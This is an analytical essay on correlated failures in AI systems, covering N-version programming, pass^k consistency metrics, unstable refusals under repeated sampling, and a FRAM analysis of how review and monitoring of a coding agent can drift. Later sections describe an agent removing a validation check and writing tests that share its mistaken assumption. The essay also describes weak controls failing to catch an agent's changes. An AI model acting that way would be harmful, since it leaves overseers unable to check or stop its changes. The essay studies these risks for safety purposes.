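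The strongest practical reply to Jaynes is that the better method, by his own account, demands more thought. Thought takes time and computing power, and sometimes nobody knows the better method yet. To test whether a large number is prime, a program can run a quick check based on a randomly chosen number. A number that isn't prime passes each check at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 20 checks is less than one in a trillion. In 2002, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a non-random test that is always right and whose running time grows at a manageable rate, but it is so much slower in practice that programmers generally kept the random one.

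Sampling from a language model involves a similar trade-off. Ten deliberately different approaches to a problem might well beat ten random attempts, but a person or a model would first have to devise them. Meyerson and colleagues suggest an easy way to make the variation more deliberate: reword the prompt between attempts, so that a quirk of one wording does not spoil them all. But more planning may add little. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* calculated that even the best possible way to spread a fixed number of attempts over different temperatures usually gives only a modest gain over a single temperature suited to that number.

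## Why do repeated attempts fail together?

Spreading ten attempts over several temperatures won't help much if a model fails at the same problems every time. The formula for pass@k assumes that attempts fail independently, so three attempts that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail only 0.1 percent of the time.

Hardware engineers have relied on this arithmetic for decades. Parts tend to wear out at unrelated times, so a machine with spares can be far more reliable than any one of its parts. But spares don't protect against a design flaw, because every copy has it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

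Software doesn't wear out, so running three copies of one program doesn't protect against its faults. In the 1970s, computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system takes the majority's output. They hoped different teams would make different mistakes. Airbus used two separate programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected if they disagreed.

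### Hard and easy inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why such programs could fail together even if their authors never met. Let θ be the probability that an attempt fails on a particular input. If two attempts are independent once the input is fixed, both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

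The second step only rearranges the definition of variance. Multiplying the average failure rates gives $(E[\theta])^2$, which leaves out the variance. Because variance is never negative, attempts fail together at least as often as that calculation predicts, and the prediction is right only if every input is equally hard.

In each of these cases, a single attempt fails 10 percent of the time on average:

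| Chance of failure on each input | Two attempts both fail | Ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every input | 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 2.5% on 80% of inputs, 40% on the other 20% | 3.25% | about 1 in 48,000 |
| 100% on a tenth of inputs, 0% on the rest | 10% | 1 in 10 |

If θ, the chance that an attempt fails, is 0.4 for a hard fifth of the inputs and 0.025 for the rest, the average of θ² is 0.8 × 0.025² + 0.2 × 0.4², or 0.0325, and nearly all of it comes from the hard inputs. An input that has failed once is more likely to be a hard one, so the next attempt fails about 32 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a first attempt. If θ is 0 or 1 for every input, retrying is useless. This is the case with greedy selection on a fully repeatable server, where every attempt gives the same output. Random draws can make a retry succeed only on inputs where θ is less than 1.

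Eckhardt and Lee also worked through an example in which about 99 percent of inputs caused no failures and each of the rest caused at most a tenth of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Because some inputs were harder than others, it took seventeen programs to reach that rate. Eckhardt and Lee assumed this pattern of difficulty because nobody had yet measured one.

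They also had to assume that the programs were a random sample from everything programmers might have written. Repeated sampling from a language model fits this assumption more closely than any group of programmers could, because every fresh run starts from the same probabilities and uses independent random numbers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the same formula to repeated sampling and reports that the remaining dependence between attempts at one problem is close to zero. The assumption fails if an agent reads notes left by an earlier run, or if the runs share a random seed.

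Bay and Yearick also calculate how much n attempts at one problem tell a tester about a model's average success rate s. They are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{s(1-s)}$$

independent attempts, where ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem. With the hard fifth, ρ is 0.0225/0.09, or 0.25, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed 4. A thousand attempts at one randomly chosen problem would tell the tester no more about the average than single attempts at four different problems. This ceiling applies to measuring the model. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds can keep rising.

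### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Programs that passed 200 random tests then ran on a million more, and Knight and Leveson compared 241 outputs per test with a trusted reference program's.

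Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of tests. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times if failures had been independent. They did so 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. The influence of a shared lecturer could not explain this, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities.

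Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two angles at which they do. The programmers also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, as we would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

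Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, blamed Knight and Leveson's result on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". His own team had removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. A NASA-led group that included one of their critics tested independence on 20 other programs and also rejected it.

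They were right about independence, but the method was still useful, and they never said otherwise. A single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, while a group of three failed on about 40, so voting prevented some 94 percent of failures. Given the programs' individual failure rates, an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a group of three to fail on about one test in a million. The groups failed about 40 times as often as that.

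In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests in a million, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Groups of three averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs, and about two-thirds of possible groups never failed.

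Using a different language did little to stop programs from failing on the same tests. Shape of Code counted the tests on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. There were only 429 such tests across the three languages, so at least two programs in each language must have failed on at least 416 of them. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who had revised the same specification to remove ambiguities, thought it did not cause the shared faults they found.

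### Different models, similar mistakes

Combining the best models from several companies may give an engineer less variety than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first set and 60 percent on the second, compared with 13 and 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

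Models that get a question wrong would be expected to agree more often than if they chose at random, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anybody. But agreement on a wrong option harms a majority vote just as much, whatever makes that option tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Some of that gap may reflect the weaker models' votes. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer.

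Agreeing on wrong answers is also different from failing on the same questions. Kim and colleagues' measure starts with questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model succeeds where another fails. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) tested five models that search the web. Of the 179 questions that at least one model solved, 49 were solved by only one. A person who could recognise a correct answer would have gained a good deal from asking all five.

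### What makes a good backup

Ecologists use the term response diversity for differences in how species that do the same job react to a disturbance. Suppose two grasses both hold the soil on a hillside. The soil stays in place through a drought if either grass survives, but if the drought kills both, the second grass provides no protection.

The same idea can be written in Eckhardt and Lee's terms. If models A and B have failure probabilities $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ on an input, then

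$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the models tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. Suppose each model fails 40 percent of the time on a fifth of inputs and 2.5 percent of the time on the rest. If the same fifth is hard for both, they fail together 3.25 percent of the time, and the second model is no better than another attempt by the first. If a different fifth is hard for each, they fail together 0.44 percent of the time, less than the 1 percent expected if their failures were independent.

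Models that write alike do not necessarily share weaknesses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most compared time to a river, and a smaller group to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts.

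Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas. They still found some convergence after allowing for this, since the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In their own test of 15 models, 80.5 percent of the metaphors for time used a river. But neither research team had a sound human comparison, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

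It is harmless for two models to choose the same metaphor, but such similarity would matter in practice if it predicted shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by giving 38 models the 100 prompts and ten separate benchmarks. After they controlled for ability, similarity of meaning barely predicted which models gave the same wrong answers.

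Tieman and Markou got better results by compressing pairs of answers together, as a computer does to make a zip file. Two texts with common patterns compress into a smaller file. The researchers repeated the process with scrambled text to correct for the mix of characters. Models whose answers had fewer patterns in common also shared fewer errors, and this held on all ten benchmarks once they controlled for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers. The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Even the least similar pairs shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether combining such models makes a system more reliable.

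### A person and an AI

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that people are better backups for AI than other models are. It responds to a laboratory safety test whose creators judged models unsafe partly because none spotted more than 70 percent of hazards. In Radpour's example, a researcher misses 20 percent of hazards and an AI misses 30 percent. Radpour multiplies these rates and concludes that the two together miss only 6 percent.

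The multiplication assumes no correlation, which Radpour defends by pointing out that models don't get tired or grow used to bad habits. This is a good argument about lapses of attention, because the model has no particular reason to overlook the same obvious hazard that a tired researcher may overlook. But some hazards are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half are obvious and half are subtle. The researcher might miss 5 percent of the obvious ones and 35 percent of the subtle ones, while the AI misses 5 percent and 55 percent. Their averages are still 20 and 30 percent, but they both miss 9.75 percent of all hazards. The AI still roughly halves the number of missed hazards, though it helps less than Radpour's figure suggests. If we knew only the averages, the share that both miss could be anything from 0 to 20 percent.

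Radpour did not measure the correlation. The paper cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. This is evidence that the combination helps, but either a less accurate AI with independent errors or a more accurate one with correlated errors could produce the same reduction. In mathematics, there is some evidence that the same problems are hard for both people and models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports that models' chance of solving a set of programming puzzles falls roughly exponentially with the time people need. Solving puzzles is very different from noticing a hazard, so this doesn't settle whether errors are correlated in laboratories.

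The calculation also assumes that the researcher keeps looking as carefully as before. Radpour accepts that uncritical deference to an AI makes errors correlated and calls this the most dangerous situation. If the researcher relaxed and missed 40 percent of hazards instead of 20, the pair would miss 12 percent even with independent errors. A researcher who stopped looking would miss everything the AI missed, which is 30 percent, compared with 20 percent when working alone. A laboratory could check for both problems by having researchers and the AI inspect the same hazards separately and counting what both missed. It could then repeat the test with researchers able to see the AI's warnings.

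## How does variation between runs affect reliability?

A laboratory that knows which hazards an AI missed also needs to know whether the AI would miss the same ones in another run. An average success rate doesn't show this. Suppose two agents each complete 90 percent of their tasks on average. One always fails the same tenth of the tasks, while the other has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, so it may fail any of them in any run.

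A measure called pass^k distinguishes them. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task, and *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) credits it to Yao and colleagues. If p is an agent's chance of success on a task, then

$$\text{pass}^k = E[p^k]$$

where E is the average over all tasks.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
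| One run succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| All 8 runs succeed (pass^8) | 90% | 43% |
| All 20 runs succeed (pass^20) | 90% | 12% |
| At least one of 2 runs succeeds (pass@2) | 90% | 99% |

### Which agent is easier to work with?

If an office gives either agent eight different tasks, picked at random, and runs each once, the agent has a 43 percent chance of completing them all. The agents differ when a task is repeated, such as a weekly sales report. The steady agent produces that report either every week or never, so one trial shows whether it can do the job. The erratic agent may produce it four weeks in a row and fail in the fifth.

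Rabanser and colleagues prefer systems that fail on the same tasks every time, because developers can investigate those failures and add safeguards. This works only if someone can recognise those tasks. If the tasks have nothing visible in common, staff will discover them one at a time.

The erratic agent is better for someone who can detect a failure and start again, but detecting failures and starting again are both difficult when an agent changes real records. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. Many failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the records, so the agent's reply was a poor guide to whether it had done the job. The test restored the records before each run, but a company that tried again without restoring them would start with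 whatever changes the failed run had made.

Real models can differ much more in consistency than in average success. In the same test, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of runs and Kimi-K3 in 57.4 percent, a gap of about 9 points. Their pass^20 scores were 47.5 and 17.6 percent, a gap of about 30 points. Kimi-K3 was still far more consistent than an agent with a 57.4 percent chance of success on every task, which would almost never succeed 20 times in a row and would therefore have a pass^20 score near zero.

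Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, found a similar contrast on 100 difficult programming tasks, with five runs of each. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks but in all five runs on only 9, while Astra did so at least once on 36 and in all five on 15. Someone who can check several attempts would therefore do better with Opus, but Astra would be the better choice when the only attempt has to be right. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming in a game engine, success fell by about 31 percentage points when agents had to succeed in all five runs rather than at least one.

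An overall benchmark score can hide this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 had the least consistent results on individual programming tasks, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points between runs. Yet its overall score was the most stable of the seven models, because high and low results on different tasks largely cancelled out. If tasks vary independently, an average over 100 of them varies only about a tenth as much as a single task does. A company that gets the same benchmark score twice has therefore learned little about whether the agent will repeat its success on a particular job.

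However, agents can lose more success to tasks they never solve than to inconsistency. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions that added hazards to the agent's surroundings. The hazards turned some tasks into ones that a model solved in only some of its four attempts, and others into ones it never solved. For all 13 models that ran four times, the tasks they never solved accounted for more of the lost success. Four attempts cannot prove that an agent is unable to do a task, since an agent with a 10 percent chance of success would fail all four about two times in three. But the result suggests that making these agents more consistent would not have recovered most of what they lost.

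### Rare outputs at scale

A failure rate that one user never notices can matter a great deal to the company running the service. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each use, 100 million uses will produce about 100 failures. A tester who tries the system 1,000 times has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing one.

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate, whether or not the failures are random. Every use might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, or one prompt in a million might cause a failure every time. Either way, 100 million uses would lead to about 100 failures, but an engineer can reproduce and fix a failure much more easily when the same prompt always causes it.

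How much failure is tolerable also depends on whether someone reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably a tenth of the time may be a useful assistant to a programmer who checks its work but unacceptable if nobody does.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to describe an agent's reliability separately from its average success. They drew four dimensions from the practice of safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve metrics:

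| Dimension | What the metrics record |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much success survives tool faults, changes in the environment and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score combining the two |
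| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations could do |

Outcome consistency matters when, for example, two airline customers with identical claims ask for refunds and an agent approves only one. To calculate it, the researchers run each task several times and find the share of runs that succeed, $\hat{p}$. The task's score is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². The steady agent therefore scores 1, and the erratic agent scores 0.8², or 0.64. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time on every task scores 0.

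These are the scores after very many runs. With only five runs per task, as in this study, chance makes agents look more consistent than they are. The erratic agent would score 0.71 on average, and a coin toss would score 0.2. An earlier version of the formula made agents look less consistent than they are, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public results page. It gave zero to every task with mixed results until outside readers noticed the mistake.

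The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and multi-step reasoning, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because an audit found errors in them. They set the temperature to zero on models that allowed it, so those models' results may look more consistent than they would under random sampling.

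Outcome consistency was still low. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. On GAIA, the amount of computing they used also varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs differ more.

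Most models scored close to the maximum for robustness to tool faults and changed data formats, but rewording the instructions affected some of them much more, especially on GAIA. The high scores for tool faults seem to conflict with the poor recovery rates that Zhu and colleagues measured, perhaps partly because Rabanser and colleagues tested failures such as timeouts and malformed replies, while Zhu and colleagues also tested permanent faults and wrong results that looked valid.

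On the other two dimensions, newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate and broke fewer rules in customer service, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. On GAIA, however, they were not noticeably better at telling which tasks they would fail.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which they added for the final version, were likewise more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. However, accuracy and reliability are closely related, since the six most reliable agents on the results page are also the six most accurate.

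The consistency formula also makes progress look slower than it is. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent and scores 1. The least accurate agent, which succeeded 16.7 percent of the time, scored 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen. If such an agent starts to solve hard tasks occasionally, it becomes more useful, but its consistency score falls. Developers therefore need to read the score alongside pass^k, which is zero for an agent that always fails.

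The strongest models can also fail consistently. On one of Vrdoljak and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero in every run, while the generally weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6 percent. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) warns that an agent may keep repeating a plan that doesn't work. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is the wrong goal for a brainstorming tool.

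### Refusals that change between runs

Safety tests often send each harmful request to a model once and record whether it refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 such requests to four small open-weight models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model classified each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests got more than one kind of reply across the 20 runs.

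Some of these changes were minor, such as a switch from a refusal to a partial answer with a warning. The requests with the least stable replies were mostly for copyrighted material like song lyrics. Requests with words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to get slightly steadier replies. The share of requests to Llama 3.1 8B that got mixed results was 32 percent with one classifier and 27 percent with another. Higher temperatures made the replies less stable, but even at a temperature of zero, nearly a tenth of requests to that model got mixed results.

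A single test matched the majority verdict of all 20 runs 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for three tests and 97.8 percent for ten. Larsen recommends at least three, which is reasonable for finding out what a model usually does. But a request that the model refuses 19 times and answers once counts as a refusal under the majority verdict, even though an attacker needs only one answer.

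Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowed a method from electronics, where engineers stress components to bring out hidden faults sooner. Broadwater sent about 90 risky prompts to four models, first three times each and then up to 100 times. Every model failed at least once on more prompts in the longer test. This was expected, because a prompt that fails 1 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of passing three tests but only a 37 percent chance of passing 100. The longer test is useful for showing which prompts fail occasionally and roughly how often.

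Broadwater then converted the failure rates at temperature zero into expected incidents per 100,000 uses:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful replies and other failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma produced between 2.5 and 11 times as many incidents as GPT-OSS, depending on what counts as an incident. A hospital would probably include gibberish, while someone concerned only with misuse might not. The rates apply only to prompts like those in the test. Most people don't send a chatbot risky requests, so 100,000 ordinary conversations would probably produce far fewer incidents.

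More randomness did not always cause more failures. GPT-OSS failed about 8 percent of the time at temperature zero and about 3 percent at 0.8. Most of its failures at zero were gibberish, possibly because of the same problem with greedy selection that made older models repeat themselves.

### Bias and variance in errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is noise and how much is a consistent tendency to be wrong. They used a standard formula from statistics:

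$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between an agent's average result and the right one, and variance is the scatter around that average. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the erratic agent averages 0.9 on every task, where a perfect agent would score 1. Its squared bias is 0.1², or 0.01, and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. These add up to its 10 percent error, and variance makes up 90 percent of that total. The steady agent has the same total error, but all of it is bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share due to variance "error-incoherence".

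They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 answers to each question. The share was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer, and on programming tasks where they took more actions. These questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short answers to the same question. Accuracy was similar, but errors in the longer answers were still more incoherent. The difficulty of the question therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter, because a model might reason for longer in the runs where it is already less certain.

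Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, variance accounted for a smaller share of errors on easy questions, while on the hardest questions its share stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Some of the variance was not strictly noise, because each sample on the multiple-choice tests came with a different set of example questions.

Separating bias from variance is useful because they need different remedies. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, but bias did not change. Averaging is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

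Hägele and colleagues conclude more broadly that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A critic writing as RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence measures only the proportion of error that comes from variance. A model with very little error could therefore count as very incoherent if nearly all of that error were variance, and it might still pursue a goal effectively. The same measure would rate a rock as perfectly coherent. A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments don't settle whether the conclusion is right.

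The objection to the measure is sound. Errors on science questions and programming tasks are also weak evidence of whether a future model would pursue dangerous goals, though they are better evidence of how models make mistakes on long tasks. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had well-defined targets, and that bias could dominate if developers trained a model towards the wrong objective.

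### Repeatable, reliable and safe

Even an agent with no variance could be dangerous. Leveson distinguishes repeatability, reliability and safety, which people often confuse. A repeatable process gives as nearly the same result each time as possible, which is what a factory wants from an assembly line. A reliable device does what it should whenever someone uses it. Safety also depends on the surroundings. A gun that fires every time is as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but it can be fired safely only in the desert, pointed away from the person firing it.

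Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, treat safety as one dimension of reliability. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because they leave safety out of their overall score so that a rare disaster is not missed behind a good average. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

Leveson adds that a procedure can work for years and then become unsafe when conditions change. Suppose an agent clears space on a company's server each night by deleting files that have a backup copy. It does this without error for a year, and every test gives the same result. Then the backup system stops working but its list of saved files remains, so the agent follows the same steps and deletes the only copies.

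## How does AI variability spread through the work around it?

The agent that deleted a company's only copies did harm because the backup its job depended on had changed. Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to map such dependencies and examine how variation in one activity affects the others.

### Functions and their connections

A FRAM model breaks work down into functions, which are activities that produce a result. Each function has up to six aspects:

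| Aspect | Meaning | Example: deleting old files |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | The nightly signal to begin |
| Output | The result | Free space on the server |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The file is on the list of backup copies |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while running | Computing power |
| Control | What guides it | The company's rules on which files to keep |
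| Time | Deadlines, durations and the order of activities | Finish before staff arrive |

The analyst links two functions when the output of one is an input, precondition or other aspect of the next. Here the backup produces the list of saved files, which is a precondition for the deletion.

Hollnagel gives three reasons why a function's output may vary. The cause can be internal, such as a nurse's fatigue or a worn part, or external, such as pressure from colleagues or an overloaded machine. The third reason, which Hollnagel considers the main one in practice, is that something the function received from an earlier function has varied.

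The simplest way to describe an output is by its timing and precision. It may come too early, on time, too late or never, and it may be precise, acceptable or imprecise, depending on what the next function needs. A precise output may make the next function less variable. An acceptable one requires some adjustment. Someone who receives an imprecise one has to interpret or check it, which takes time they needed for other things.

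Variability can grow or shrink as it passes from one function to the next. ICAO's *FRAM* (2024), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives the example of a badly placed coffee filter, which could fall along with the powder. People usually check the filter first, so the mistake has no effect. If they are in a hurry and don't check, the misplaced filter ruins the coffee.

By default, FRAM treats machines as stable, because engineers design them to be predictable. It treats people as varying often and widely, and organisations as varying just as widely but slowly. Analysts can depart from these defaults, and Hollnagel accepts that software may vary because its inner workings are too complicated for anyone to know fully.

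### Why the resonance is "functional"

In physics, resonance occurs when small pushes at the right frequency build up into a large movement, as when soldiers marching in step make a suspension bridge sway. In stochastic resonance, random noise makes a weak signal detectable. Suppose a sensor responds only to levels above 1, and a signal never rises above 0.8. Adding random noise sometimes pushes the total above 1, mostly when the signal is near its peak, so the sensor starts to detect the signal.

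FRAM also deals with variations that are too small to notice separately but have a noticeable effect together. Hollnagel calls this functional rather than stochastic resonance because the variations come from how the system works, not random noise. People adjust to conditions and to each other with some regularity, so an analyst can work out which adjustments are likely to coincide.

Suppose a coding agent makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of its changes to a program, and a human reviewer skims 20 percent of the changes. If the mistakes and the skimming are unrelated, 2 percent of changes are both faulty and skimmed. But suppose half the changes come in busy weeks, when developers give the agent vaguer instructions. In those weeks the agent makes mistakes in 18 percent of changes and the reviewer skims 36 percent. In quiet weeks the figures are 2 and 4 percent. The averages are still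 10 and 20 percent, but about 3.3 percent of changes are now both faulty and skimmed, because mistakes and skimming increase in the same weeks.

If the agent's mistakes came only from random draws, at the same rate every week, the figure would stay at 2 percent no matter how much the reviewer's habits changed with the workload. Random sampling can cause a mistake, but the shared deadline is what makes mistakes more common when the reviewer is busy.

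### One code change inside an AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied FRAM to a coding agent in a generic AI company. They asked whether ordinary variability could leave the company unable to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm, even if its controls worked as designed. Their model has four functions that vary: a developer uses the agent, the agent writes code, automated tests and a human reviewer determine whether it is accepted, and a monitoring system examines the agent's activity. They treated the company's computing infrastructure and policies as a stable background.

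Carlucci and colleagues had to override FRAM's default for machines because the agent's output varies as often and as widely as a person's and depends on context. But the agent works much faster than a person and without "the social accountability or situational awareness that constrains human variability". A nurse who might have to explain why she skipped a check, for instance, has a reason not to skip it. They list random sampling as only one source of the agent's variability. Others include the limits of its ability, the quality of its instructions and the code it reads.

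Suppose a developer asks the agent to speed up a program that processes orders, but doesn't mention that some orders arrive as bulk uploads instead of through the website. The agent removes a check for negative quantities and explains that the website's order form already rejects them. It also writes tests, which pass but only use orders from the form. Tests often share an agent's assumptions because, as *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out, developers rarely write them before prompting and the tests come with the code.

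The developer reads the explanation and submits the change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it is added to the company's shared code. The reviewer confirms that the form rejects negative quantities and approves the change. The system then accepts the next bulk upload that contains a typing error.

A small gap in the developer's prompt became a fault in the shared code, even though the prompt was good enough for most purposes, the agent's explanation was true of the website, and the reviewer did check something. The problem could also have shrunk if the developer had tested a bulk upload or the reviewer had asked where else orders come from. Carlucci and colleagues consider the reviewer's decision the most exposed point because it depends on the developer, the agent, the company's policies and the monitoring system. The monitoring report may also come too late to help, since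 AI companies describe checking agents' sessions after they end.

### Four patterns

Carlucci and colleagues then asked what would happen if several functions were at the loose end of their acceptable range at once. They describe four patterns, none of which requires random sampling, although sampling can affect how some of them develop.

**Correlated drift.** A company's policies determine the agent's instructions and permissions, the review rules and the monitoring settings. Over months, staff grant exceptions, retire alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules as the number of changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures, such as productivity targets and weariness with false alarms, weaken every control, so a problem that gets past one is more likely to get past the others.

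Growing volume speeds this up. Anthropic reports that the number of changes it merges each day has grown more than tenfold. Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that an agent now lands 65 percent of that team's product engineering pull requests. A fully repeatable agent would lead to the same drift, because the drift is in the organisation, which changes slowly and widely, as FRAM's default for organisations would suggest.

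When a company replaces the model behind its agent, the agent's behavior changes overnight, but the monitoring system and the reviewers' expectations still fit the old model. Reviewers who have learned where the old model tends to make mistakes may look in the wrong places. This would also happen with deterministic models, but random sampling makes the change harder to detect. If both models were deterministic, a tester could give each the same 50 tasks under the same conditions, and any difference in output would come from the replacement. With sampling, outputs vary even when the model stays the same, so the tester has to compare error rates. Suppose the old model leaves out a necessary check in 2 percent of tasks and the new one in 6 percent. A tester who examines 50 tasks done by the new model has about a one in five chance of finding at most one omission, which is the old model's average.

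**Agent-written code as the reference.** The agent reads existing code before it writes more. As its own work accumulates, the tests, the documentation and the reviewers' sense of what is normal increasingly reflect its earlier choices. An agent that later works on the order program will find no check for negative quantities and may treat its absence as company practice. Carlucci and colleagues discuss systematic biases here, which a deterministic model can also have.

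Random draws can add to the problem by turning an accident into a convention. Suppose a codebase has two files that store dates in different ways, and each new file copies the method of an existing file picked at random. After 100 new files, the share of files using the first method is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 99 percent. The share changes little after that, so the early draws largely determine how the company stores dates.

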